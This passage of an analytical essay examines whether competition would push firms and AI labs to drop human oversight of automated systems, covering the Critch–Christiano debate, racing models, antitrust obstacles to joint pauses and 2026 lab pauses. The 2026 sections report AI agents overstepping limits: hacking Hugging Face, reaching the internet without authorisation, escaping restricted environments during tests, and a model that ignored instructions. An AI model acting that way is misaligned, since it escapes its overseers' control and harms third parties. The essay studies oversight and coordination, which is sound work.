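Slower growth alone can't produce that result. While the economy doubles, a firm that grows at half the average rate keeps 2^(−1/2), or 71%, of its share. Even a firm that doesn't grow keeps half. To be ruined that early, a firm has to shrink, so Critch needs something more abrupt than slow compounding. Customers leaving as soon as a rival is cheaper would be enough, and so would a profit margin too thin to cover the cost of human review.

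The other possible loss is speed. Suppose human approval takes two days. If a deal takes thirty days to arrange, approval makes it take about 7% longer. If automated companies learn to arrange the same deal in an hour, approval makes it take 49 times as long, even though the people are no slower than before. A firm could avoid most of this delay by checking a sample of deals afterwards, but only where it can undo a bad one.

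One commenter suspected that Christiano expected checks on an AI system to become much harder as the system grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy, perhaps a couple of days' work for one team, but to become uncompetitive anyway. The commenter called this guess unsubstantiated, but it fits what each of them wrote. Christiano calculated the cost of the things people want from the economy, whereas Critch's story is about the time people need to stay in control of it. That time could be expensive even when the things themselves are cheap.

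Christiano asked several times where the advantage would come from. Critch first replied with the story of two cultures, in which a subculture devoted to efficiency slowly takes over one of them. Christiano said this didn't answer his question. He wanted to know why people who want power for its own sake would do better than people who care about human flourishing, who can also invest their money to gain influence. Critch answered that anyone seeking influence would find it easiest to copy the power-seekers or invest in them, and that the power-seekers would cooperate well with one another because they share a single aim. He drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate better than mixed ones.

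But this explains only how the power-seekers' lead could grow, and Christiano wanted to know how they got it. He also doubted that companies competing for profit would do one another favours, since an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch replied that negotiations were faster in his story and that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. He did not fully answer the question, and proposed to sort out the confusions in a new post.

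Faster negotiation is a weak answer as it stands, because a company that serves its shareholders' real interests can automate its negotiations too. Critch has to show that dropping human purposes or human checks gives a firm an advantage beyond what it gains by automating. Skipping the two-day approval could give it one, but he didn't work this out.

Christiano also noticed some tension with Critch's earlier writing, which had treated reliability as nearly the only thing that decides when companies deploy a technology. In the Production Web, companies accept less reliable systems to get more capable ones. Critch explained that he had meant reliability as a threshold. He expected companies to wait until a system was reliable enough to serve their own stakeholders, and thought this standard would be too low to protect everyone else.

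### Why aviation went slowly

In commercial aviation that threshold is very high. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, published in August 2020, Will Hunt, a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed experts from across the industry. He found limited evidence of a race to the bottom on AI safety and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top, according to the university's announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *Aviation industry shows*.

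*Research summary* (Gupta 2020) explains that intense competition and very thin margins give aviation firms a strong reason to automate. They nevertheless began with predictive maintenance, route planning and decision support, and didn't hand over full control of the flight. They also invested in testing and verification without being told to. Military aviation was even more cautious. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected because doubts about any aircraft are bad for everyone who sells tickets. Their objections were so strong that Airbus retracted the advertisement.

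Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and market forces keep these companies from racing to the bottom on safety, by making firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds these mechanisms mostly missing in AI. Few uses of AI need a regulator's approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe a system is.

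Hunt's own article in Fortune (2020) suggests that firms' caution may not have been entirely voluntary. Andy Taylor, who worked for Britain's air traffic control provider NATS, wanted an AI system to notice when a plane had cleared the runway and tell the next plane. His biggest obstacle was the lack of AI safety rules for aviation. Certifying aircraft usually involves analysing every possible input and output, which often doesn't work for a machine learning model. Manufacturers knew new rules were coming and didn't want to spend heavily on a product those rules might exclude.

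Part of the slowness came from a rule that held back every manufacturer, so each one lost little by waiting. Hunt's study is good evidence against the idea that competition always reduces safety, and it suggests that a common rule can let firms hold back without losing much. It provides much less evidence about a firm that holds back while its rivals are free to go ahead, as in Critch's story.

Regulators did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people within five months. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) blames competition, saying that Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and put pressure on inspectors. Gupta's summary instead takes the crashes as a lesson in the fines, lost contracts and damage to its reputation that a manufacturer can expect. Those penalties were heavy, but the prospect of them hadn't prevented the shortcuts.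 Courts and customers could at least tell whose aircraft had crashed, whereas in the Production Web they can't easily show that a company has done any harm.

### What a lead buys

Frontier AI companies don't have to wait for certification the way aircraft makers do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies Critch's premise to them: a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer.

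A firm may lose far less than that by slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of its computing power devoted to research, a lab gets through this period in 18 months. If it halves the research share to 25%, it takes only 22.1 months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so halving the share lowers the speed by about 29%. In the model, the lab's stock of computers also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of them when it reaches the later stages.

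If *T* is the arrival time in months and *x* the research share, the calibrated formula is:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

The formula can also be used to calculate how much a company that is ahead could cut its research share without falling behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied several of Gan's inputs, puts the leading country's lead over its closest rival at four to eight months. If a company had a four-month lead and its rival kept going at full speed, the company could cut its research share from 50% to about 25% and still arrive no later than the rival. With an eight-month lead, it could cut the share to about 14%. A company with no lead would fall behind after any cut.

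Gan offers these numbers as illustrations, not as estimates for any real lab, and his model can't determine how much labs fear losing. At a research share of 50%, one more month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the harm would explain passing up a reduction of only 0.0075. The prize for arriving first accounts for the rest because Gan sets the labs' sensitivity to that prize at whatever value makes them choose 50%. He also leaves out what customers pay for the computing power that labs move out of research, and counting it would make slowing down more attractive.

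Anthropic's policy follows a similar logic. In February 2026 the company changed its commitment to pause, making it conditional on the company's lead over its rivals. That makes sense for one firm, since a leader can slow down without losing its place. But the condition would achieve little if every lab adopted it, because only the leader would ever hold back, and in a close race nobody would, even though that is when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

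Debts and contracts can make even a small slowdown expensive. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years. An investor whose fortune grows 4% more slowly, as in Christiano's example, is still rich, but a company that has promised to buy computing power on the assumption of rapid growth could fail if growth was somewhat slower.

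### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI stopped some of its own work more than once in 2026, which provides a small test. In July, its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Time magazine cover story, adds that OpenAI had a tool for monitoring its models' reasoning but hadn't switched it on because it had underestimated what the models could do. If that second-hand account is right, the expense of safety measures had little to do with the lapse.

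The next pause began after an agent reached the internet without authorisation, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* dates to 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. On 28 September it also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best model that frequently ignored instructions. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the paused models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

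Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also paused some of its work during 2026, but it released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI held back the upgrade (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). OpenAI had a substitute ready, GPT-6.1 Sol, and launched it a day later at a fifth of its flagship's price.

Customers and investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI for the August pause. A month after OpenAI announced it, in mid-September, the 70,000 business customers of Ramp, a finance startup, briefly spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, according to Ramp. On 1 October the Japanese investor SoftBank put in another $10 billion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March.

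None of this isolates the effect of pausing. OpenAI was cutting its prices at the time, and it might have gained more customers if it had released the upgrade. The only loss from caution in the reports was Anthropic's. Some users balked at the guardrails on its Fable 5 model, but price was also driving customers away.

The pauses were also short, and OpenAI benefited from them. Eleven days is about 2% of the 18 months in Gan's model. During the September pause, the company set its own agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found software flaws that let them reach the live internet. Any company would want to fix those flaws, whatever its rivals were doing. A company would lose much more by keeping people in charge of decisions for years while competitors removed them. The closest parallel in this episode is the ban on internet access that OpenAI adopted when it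 resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any resulting slowdown in research would last as long as the ban.

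## Whether firms could agree among themselves to slow down

A slowdown that would ruin one firm acting alone may be bearable if all its competitors slow down too. The obvious remedy for rivals who dislike how fast they are delegating is therefore to agree on a slower pace. Critch expects them not to, and his explanation in the comments under his post is more specific than anything in the Production Web story.

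### The boards that stop checking

In the scenario Critch described to Christiano, company boards give up their regular meetings with their automated chief executives because the meetings make them slower than their rivals. Each board tells its system to act more and more often without what Critch calls an alignment check-in, while wishing the other boards would stop doing the same. Neither the boards nor their automated executives reach an agreement, and every company drifts away from what its directors wanted.

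The boards would plausibly drop their meetings, since each is responding sensibly to its rivals. The pessimistic assumption is that no bargain follows. The directors know what they are giving up and would welcome a deal, so Critch needs to explain why they don't get one. He says very little about this, only attributing the outcome to "failed or non-existent bargaining" and pointing in brackets to antitrust law. Elsewhere in the thread he regrets not having written "bargaining failure" or "bargaining non-starter" at more points in the story. That would have made his meaning clearer, but it wouldn't have explained why the bargaining fails.

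Critch's own restaurant example suggests that it might be easier for firms to strike a bargain than for one firm to act alone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he says that to keep one walker away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group than that one person. Similarly, a board that wouldn't dare restore its monthly meetings alone might readily agree to a rule that restored them everywhere.

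The story also moves slowly, with the boards dropping their meetings gradually, so any of them could propose a deal at any point. A commenter observed that all of Critch's slow scenarios require "a certain amount of stupidity and lack of coordination" to persist for a while. The commenter could find no exact historical precedent, though the response to COVID-19, the lead-up to the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis came close.

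### Critch's odds

Critch thought humanity was on track to fail at this bargain without significant progress on what he called AI bargaining, which involves a lot of work on fairness and transparency. If humanity survives, he expected most of the credit to go to technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance, and less to alignment.

He put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more. In that scenario, two or more cultures each gradually give up control over their technology until everyone dies, though no one wanted this. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single system at most at about 3%. He gave both as betting prices, meaning he would buy the first bet at 10% and sell the second at 3%.

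Critch showed no calculation behind these numbers, and we can't infer much from a floor of 10% about how likely he thought failure was. Even someone who was certain of disaster without new work would arrive at 15% if they were 85% confident that the new work would succeed. His remark that both figures had fallen significantly in about three years is more informative. He attributed this to computer scientists becoming more willing to discuss harmful outcomes and governments beginning to press for regulation of the industry. He evidently thinks that a society's ability to coordinate can improve quickly, and for fairly ordinary reasons.

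The two figures also don't measure how much danger comes from failed agreements and how much from misaligned machines. Carl Shulman agreed that a rebellion involving software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, but he expected that aligning each system reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk.

### Could the machines strike the bargain?

Critch says in passing that the automated executives also fail to reach a deal. One commenter doubted that they would fail, arguing that if each system serves its owner, the owner can ask it to design a cooperative successor. The commenter added that an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its peers would do the same.

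The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why a small probability could be enough. Two firms that both restrict delegation get 3 each, two that both delegate get 2 each, and a firm that restricts alone gets 1. Suppose a firm adopts the rule "restrict if inspection shows that my rival follows this same rule, and otherwise delegate". It gets 3 against a rival with the same rule and 2 against a rival that simply delegates, the same as it would get by delegating. If *p* is the probability that the rival has adopted the rule, the firm gains *p* on average, before subtracting the burden of inspection. If inspection lowers its payoff by 0.05, the rule is worth adopting once *p* exceeds 5%. In the ordinary game, a firm does better by delegating however much it trusts its rival to restrict.

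All of this depends on the inspection catching rivals that fake compliance with the rule. A rival that fakes it successfully leaves the firm with 1 instead of 2, so each percentage point of the chance of meeting such a rival cancels a percentage point of *p*. If 10% of rivals could fake compliance, more than 15% would have to follow the rule honestly.

Critch knows this line of research well, and his author page lists open-source game theory, which studies players who can read one another's programs, among his interests. In the comments he cited blockchain contracts as an early example of a technology that lets people commit openly to cooperative strategies, though he denied that blockchains would save the world. So he thinks that people lack the tools for the bargain and that too few researchers are building them, not that the bargain is impossible.

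Shulman was sceptical that this research would help much, because aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems came earlier, among the humans developing AI. Christiano expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people, so he valued work on existing institutions above most technical research on groups of AI agents. Critch maintained that the AI case was different in kind, or at least tied to existential risk in a distinctive way. If Shulman is right about the timing, firms would have to agree to slow down before they have AI systems capable of arranging the agreement for them.

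### Do production-maximisers cooperate better?

Critch also suggested that the parts of rival cultures devoted to production would cooperate with each other more successfully than the cultures themselves could. He inferred this from Wei Dai's idea that uniform values make groups better at coordinating, an advantage that AI might strengthen. Each part would do what its own culture asked of it, which is to work faster and keep up with the other side, and together they would overwhelm both cultures.

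Christiano's example of the widget makers is a reason to doubt Critch's view. For Critch to be right, the American and Chinese widget industries must coordinate with each other better than the two countries do. But an American firm does better by selling its methods than by giving them away, and selling them would also benefit the United States most, so Christiano saw no difference between the industry's interests and the country's. Firms that wanted to share infrastructure would face the same bargaining problem as anybody else.

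Critch's reply about two monopolies that agree to charge each other less is sound, as a standard kind of example shows. Suppose one company has a monopoly on steel and another on the machines made from it, neither has any other costs, and customers buy 12 − *P* machines at price *P*. If each company sets its own price, the steelmaker charges 6 for the steel in each machine, the machine maker charges 9 per machine, and they sell three machines. The steelmaker earns 18 and the machine maker 9. If the steelmaker supplies steel free for a fixed fee, the machine maker charges 6, sells six machines and takes in 36. Any fee between 18 and 27 leaves both companies better off, and the customers gain too.

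But these companies can agree to a contract without sharing any values. Both want profit, and a company that cared about its shareholders' grandchildren would sign the same contract. If both cared only about production, they wouldn't need to argue over the fee, because neither would care who kept the money. That would save very little time in a story where companies already negotiate at machine speed.

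Critch's argument is also hard to reconcile with his account of how the companies spread, in which those that earn more displace the others. A company that gives up profit to help a fellow producer earns less, so selection should remove it. Either the companies compete for profit and have no special tendency to help one another, or they work for a common cause and the story doesn't explain their success.

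He gives a better version of the claim elsewhere in his comments, where he mentions bargaining successes on simple objectives like production and failures on complex ones like safeguarding human values. Two companies can write a contract for a thousand tonnes of steel and weigh what arrives, but they would find it much harder to write one requiring directors to understand the decisions made in their name. They could require something countable instead, such as twelve meetings a year, but the directors might learn nothing at them. This version relies on the gap between goals and proxies that Christiano described in 2019, rather than on a subculture that loves power, and it gives a reason why firms that trade easily might still fail to agree on restraint.

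### A race in which nobody can promise

As further support, Critch's post cites the race to the bottom on safety among AI companies as an example of a robust agent-agnostic process. It refers to a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Shulman later argued against Critch in the comments on the post.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins,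 and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win but gets a more dangerous AI if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the point where no team gains by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, that point is

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

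More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A larger *μ* raises it, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains little. Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
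|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. Teams without it may also cut corners, but a team has reason to cut more if it knows that it is very weak or that a rival is very close behind. However, more information and more teams do not always increase the risk. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

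The model in "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, can't show whether rivals would agree to slow down, because it gives them no way to make a binding promise. Each team chooses its own level of safety, and the solution is by definition a set of choices that no team would want to change alone. Armstrong and colleagues mention that trust between teams might make a safer agreement possible, but they don't work out how.

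The model can still show how much each team would gain from such an agreement. With five teams, enmity 1, *μ* at 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 if there is no agreement. Its expected payoff is then 0.08, a one-in-five chance of winning multiplied by a 40% chance that the AI works. If all five keep full safety, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected payoff rises to 0.2.

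The best way to cheat on that agreement is to lower one's safety to 0.7. That raises the chance of winning from 20% to 35% and the expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.245. So a team gains 0.045 by cheating and loses 0.12 if the agreement collapses. A penalty slightly above 0.045 would deter cheating if cheats were always caught, and one slightly above 0.09 would be enough if they were caught half the time. Under the same assumptions that produce a 60% chance of disaster, the agreement could therefore be fairly easy to enforce, although a team that builds the first powerful AI by cheating may be hard to punish afterwards.

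Enforcement requires inspection, which the information result complicates. The teams would have to learn one another's safety levels without learning who was ahead, but anyone who examines a system closely enough to judge its safety will probably find out how capable it is. Secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

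### When restraint becomes rational

Askell and colleagues start from the opposite end and list what would make a company choose to cooperate. Write *a* for what each firm gets when both restrain themselves, *b* for what a lone restrainer gets, *c* for what a firm gets by breaking ranks alone, and *d* for what each gets when neither holds back. With *p* again as the probability that the other firm cooperates, restraint is rational if

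*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions help to satisfy this, one for each letter:

- High trust: *p* is high.
- Shared upside: *a* is high, so mutual restraint is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: *b* is not too low, so a firm that restrains itself alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: *c* is low, so a firm gains little by exploiting the restraint of others.
- Shared downside: *d* is low, so everyone suffers if nobody holds back.

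Critch says that the boards in his story prefer mutual restraint to what they have, so *a* is greater than *d*, and that a board that keeps its meetings when the others don't falls behind, so *b* is low. He doesn't say how far the boards trust one another or what would happen to one that signed an agreement and cheated. Whether a bargain holds depends on both, so the story would end differently under different assumptions about them.

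Askell and colleagues also propose ways to change the numbers, such as correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, doing research together, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding or punishing companies for their conduct. They recommend that rivals increase openness a little at a time, because a company gains little by cheating on a small step. Critch's boards could do the same, restoring one meeting each quarter and checking that the others had done so before restoring the next. But distrust can also build on itself, and one board that quietly skipped its meetings could start that process.

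Askell and colleagues' examples from other industries suggest that firms regulate themselves better with government backing. American chemical companies regulate themselves through a programme called Responsible Care, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

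Neither analysis bears much on *What failure looks like*, because Christiano hardly discusses agreements between firms there. The attempts at restraint in his 2019 story come mainly from reformers, regulators and governments. He came closer to the subject in the 2021 comments, where he wrote that if the main danger from competition was war or a race into space, it would be important to think about the agreements and treaties that humans, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange.

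### Why a joint pause might be illegal

The most concrete reason Critch gives for why firms might be unable to agree to slow down is antitrust law, which he mentions in brackets. Antitrust law exists because some collective action problems among companies are good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which sellers would like to end but customers would like to continue. The law can't easily let rivals escape harmful races while keeping them in useful ones.

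Felstead (2026) explains the American antitrust law in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a central example. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

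The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it and the others pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers meet defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the scheme raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement. If they all sign a contract, a court might condemn it outright. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

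Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work by giving each company reason to believe that its rivals have stopped, but a plaintiff would use the same terms to prove a conspiracy.

Felstead doubts that a safety defense would protect the companies even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general whom a friendly federal government can't restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a working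 agreement raises each firm's payoff from 2 to 3. If the expected legal cost of signing is more than 1, even a firm that fully trusts its rivals should refuse.

Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle for Critch's boards than for AI developers. A rule that every company must hold regular meetings with its automated chief executive doesn't directly limit what companies make or sell, so a court would have less reason to condemn it outright. But the rule would still slow production, and the boards would have to defend it with an argument much like the one the engineers lost with.

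Antitrust law also doesn't justify the general pessimism that Critch draws from his story, because governments can change it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that American policy could allow joint testing, shared information and pooled resources without giving up its main principles. In a shorter Lawfare article in March 2026, he proposed safe harbours, which are defined kinds of cooperation that the law would protect. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for safety work among AI companies. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute in which Congress requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because they would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring.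 He thought this unlikely in the near term. He also opposes any general exemption, because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

### What the AI companies offered in 2026

A company's statement about slowing down counts for more when the company risks more by going back on it. A company that endorses a slowdown only says that it approves of the idea. A company that promises to slow down loses some reputation if it doesn't. If it makes a binding commitment, another party can penalize it for breaking that commitment.

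In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. Askell and colleagues note that the company cited concerns about race dynamics. But a company in a close race could easily persuade itself that its rival was not value-aligned or not safety-conscious, in which case the promise would not apply.

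In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. According to Felstead, no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's institute had written that the company would expect to slow or temporarily halt its work if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. The statement appears in an essay, discussed by Felstead, on AI systems that design their own successors. It is close to the rule described earlier, under which a firm restricts only if inspection shows that its rival does too, but it is a forecast of the company's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. The essay called for several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able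 to verify that the others had stopped, with agreed terms for what starts a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. No institution yet existed that could fill the adjudicator's role.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. A day later, 1,224 people had signed and both companies had endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need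 to slow AI development.

The signatories, who included senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were in much the same situation as Critch's boards. They acknowledged that no lab was in a position to slow down alone. Askell and colleagues think that cooperation may not start until rivals know they share a concern, and the signed statement makes that shared concern hard to deny. It also counts against the idea that competitors would continue towards disaster, each privately wishing the others would stop, without anybody proposing a deal.

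Their proposal was modest, however. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. No signatory agreed to slow down, either then or if some later condition were met. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the statement may have raised trust a little, but it did nothing to protect a company that held back alone or to penalise one that raced ahead.

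The signatories addressed the US government instead of one another, which also avoided the legal risk that Felstead describes, whether or not they had it in mind. A government can impose a limit that the companies might not be able to negotiate lawfully among themselves. But a US law would bind only developers under US jurisdiction, and Anthropic's offer depended on labs in other countries stopping too.

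## What the structural view assumes about rival states

Companies that can't negotiate a limit among themselves can ask a government to impose one, but states have no government above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write in their 2019 Lawfare article that the usual obstacle to good rules within a country is a regulator short of money and expertise. Countries trying to restrain one another would also need a competent regulator, and they lack a legitimate authority to put its rules into effect.

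### Two directions of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change the situation leaders face, so that even competent and well-meaning ones feel pressured into dangerous choices. They also argue that the existing situation affects how people build and use AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the first direction with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and one prominent reading is that this helped turn fear and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

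Nuclear deterrence could fail in a similar way. It works as long as each state can strike back after being hit. If AI helps a rival track missiles and submarines, a state may doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. In a crisis, that doubt gives it a reason to fire first, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. In cyber operations, AI may strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would give each side more reason to break into the other's networks in advance.

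The main example of the second direction is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brakes off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

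The military equivalent comes from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. He thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and their "machine speed" put it at a disadvantage. If both sides think as Work does, they are in a stag hunt, where restraint can last as long as each expects it of the other. But each has to judge whether the other has already started adopting the weapons.

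Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list questions to ask about any new technology, such as whether it blurs the line between attack and defence, spreads easily, or makes misunderstandings more likely. Two of their questions bear on whether states can agree. The first is whether a system can be made faster or stronger by making it less safe, in which case a state gains something by cutting corners. The second is whether the competition looks winner-take-all, in which case a state that holds back alone expects to lose everything. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, the first condition raises the payoff for defecting, and the second lowers the payoff for restraint when no other state holds back.

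### How hard they think agreement is

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call collective action a difficult problem, especially between countries, and say that success isn't guaranteed even if all their conditions for a working norm are met. But they don't predict failure, estimate how hard an agreement on AI would be, or answer the questions they raise.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" makes two recommendations that make sense only if a society can get better at reaching agreement. The first is that social scientists and historians should join the engineers and ethicists who work on AI policy, because many of those scholars spend their careers studying how outcomes arise that nobody wanted. The second is that people should start thinking about shared norms and institutions while things are fairly calm, so that governments in a crisis don't have to settle how to negotiate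 before they can negotiate anything.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can cooperate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is still in force. The missile treaty of 1972 lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, so the article's qualification that such efforts worked "at least for a while" is necessary. Two successes show that agreement is possible but not how often it happens, and the article discusses no failures alongside them.

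The missile treaty is the closer parallel to military AI. The two enemies that signed it had a good reason to promise not to defend themselves.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained that reason in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer, although none of them wanted to attack another. Jervis analysed this with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. His list of what encourages cooperation closely resembles the five conditions that Askell and colleagues later applied to AI companies.

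He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he measured partly by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset a dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. The other is whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together these give four cases:

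| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell them apart | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can be safe without threatening each other much |
| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression pays | Safest: states can defend themselves without alarming anyone |

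Suppose one state spends $10 billion on forces that could attack. If its rival needs 50 cents to offset each dollar, it spends $5 billion. If the first state can't tell whether this spending is for attack or defense and responds in the same proportion, it spends another $2.5 billion, and the rounds keep shrinking until the two states' combined spending levels off at $20 billion. If each dollar takes $1.25 to offset, every round is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. But if the rival buys something that plainly can't attack, such as fortifications, the first state doesn't have to respond.

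Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. No state can reliably protect its cities from them, so states protect themselves by being able to retaliate. Missile submarines that are hard to find make their owner safer without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. Missile defences do threaten that ability, because a state that has them might strike first and then intercept the few missiles its rival had left. Both superpowers could therefore gain from giving up most of their missile defences.

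### Delegation under the security dilemma

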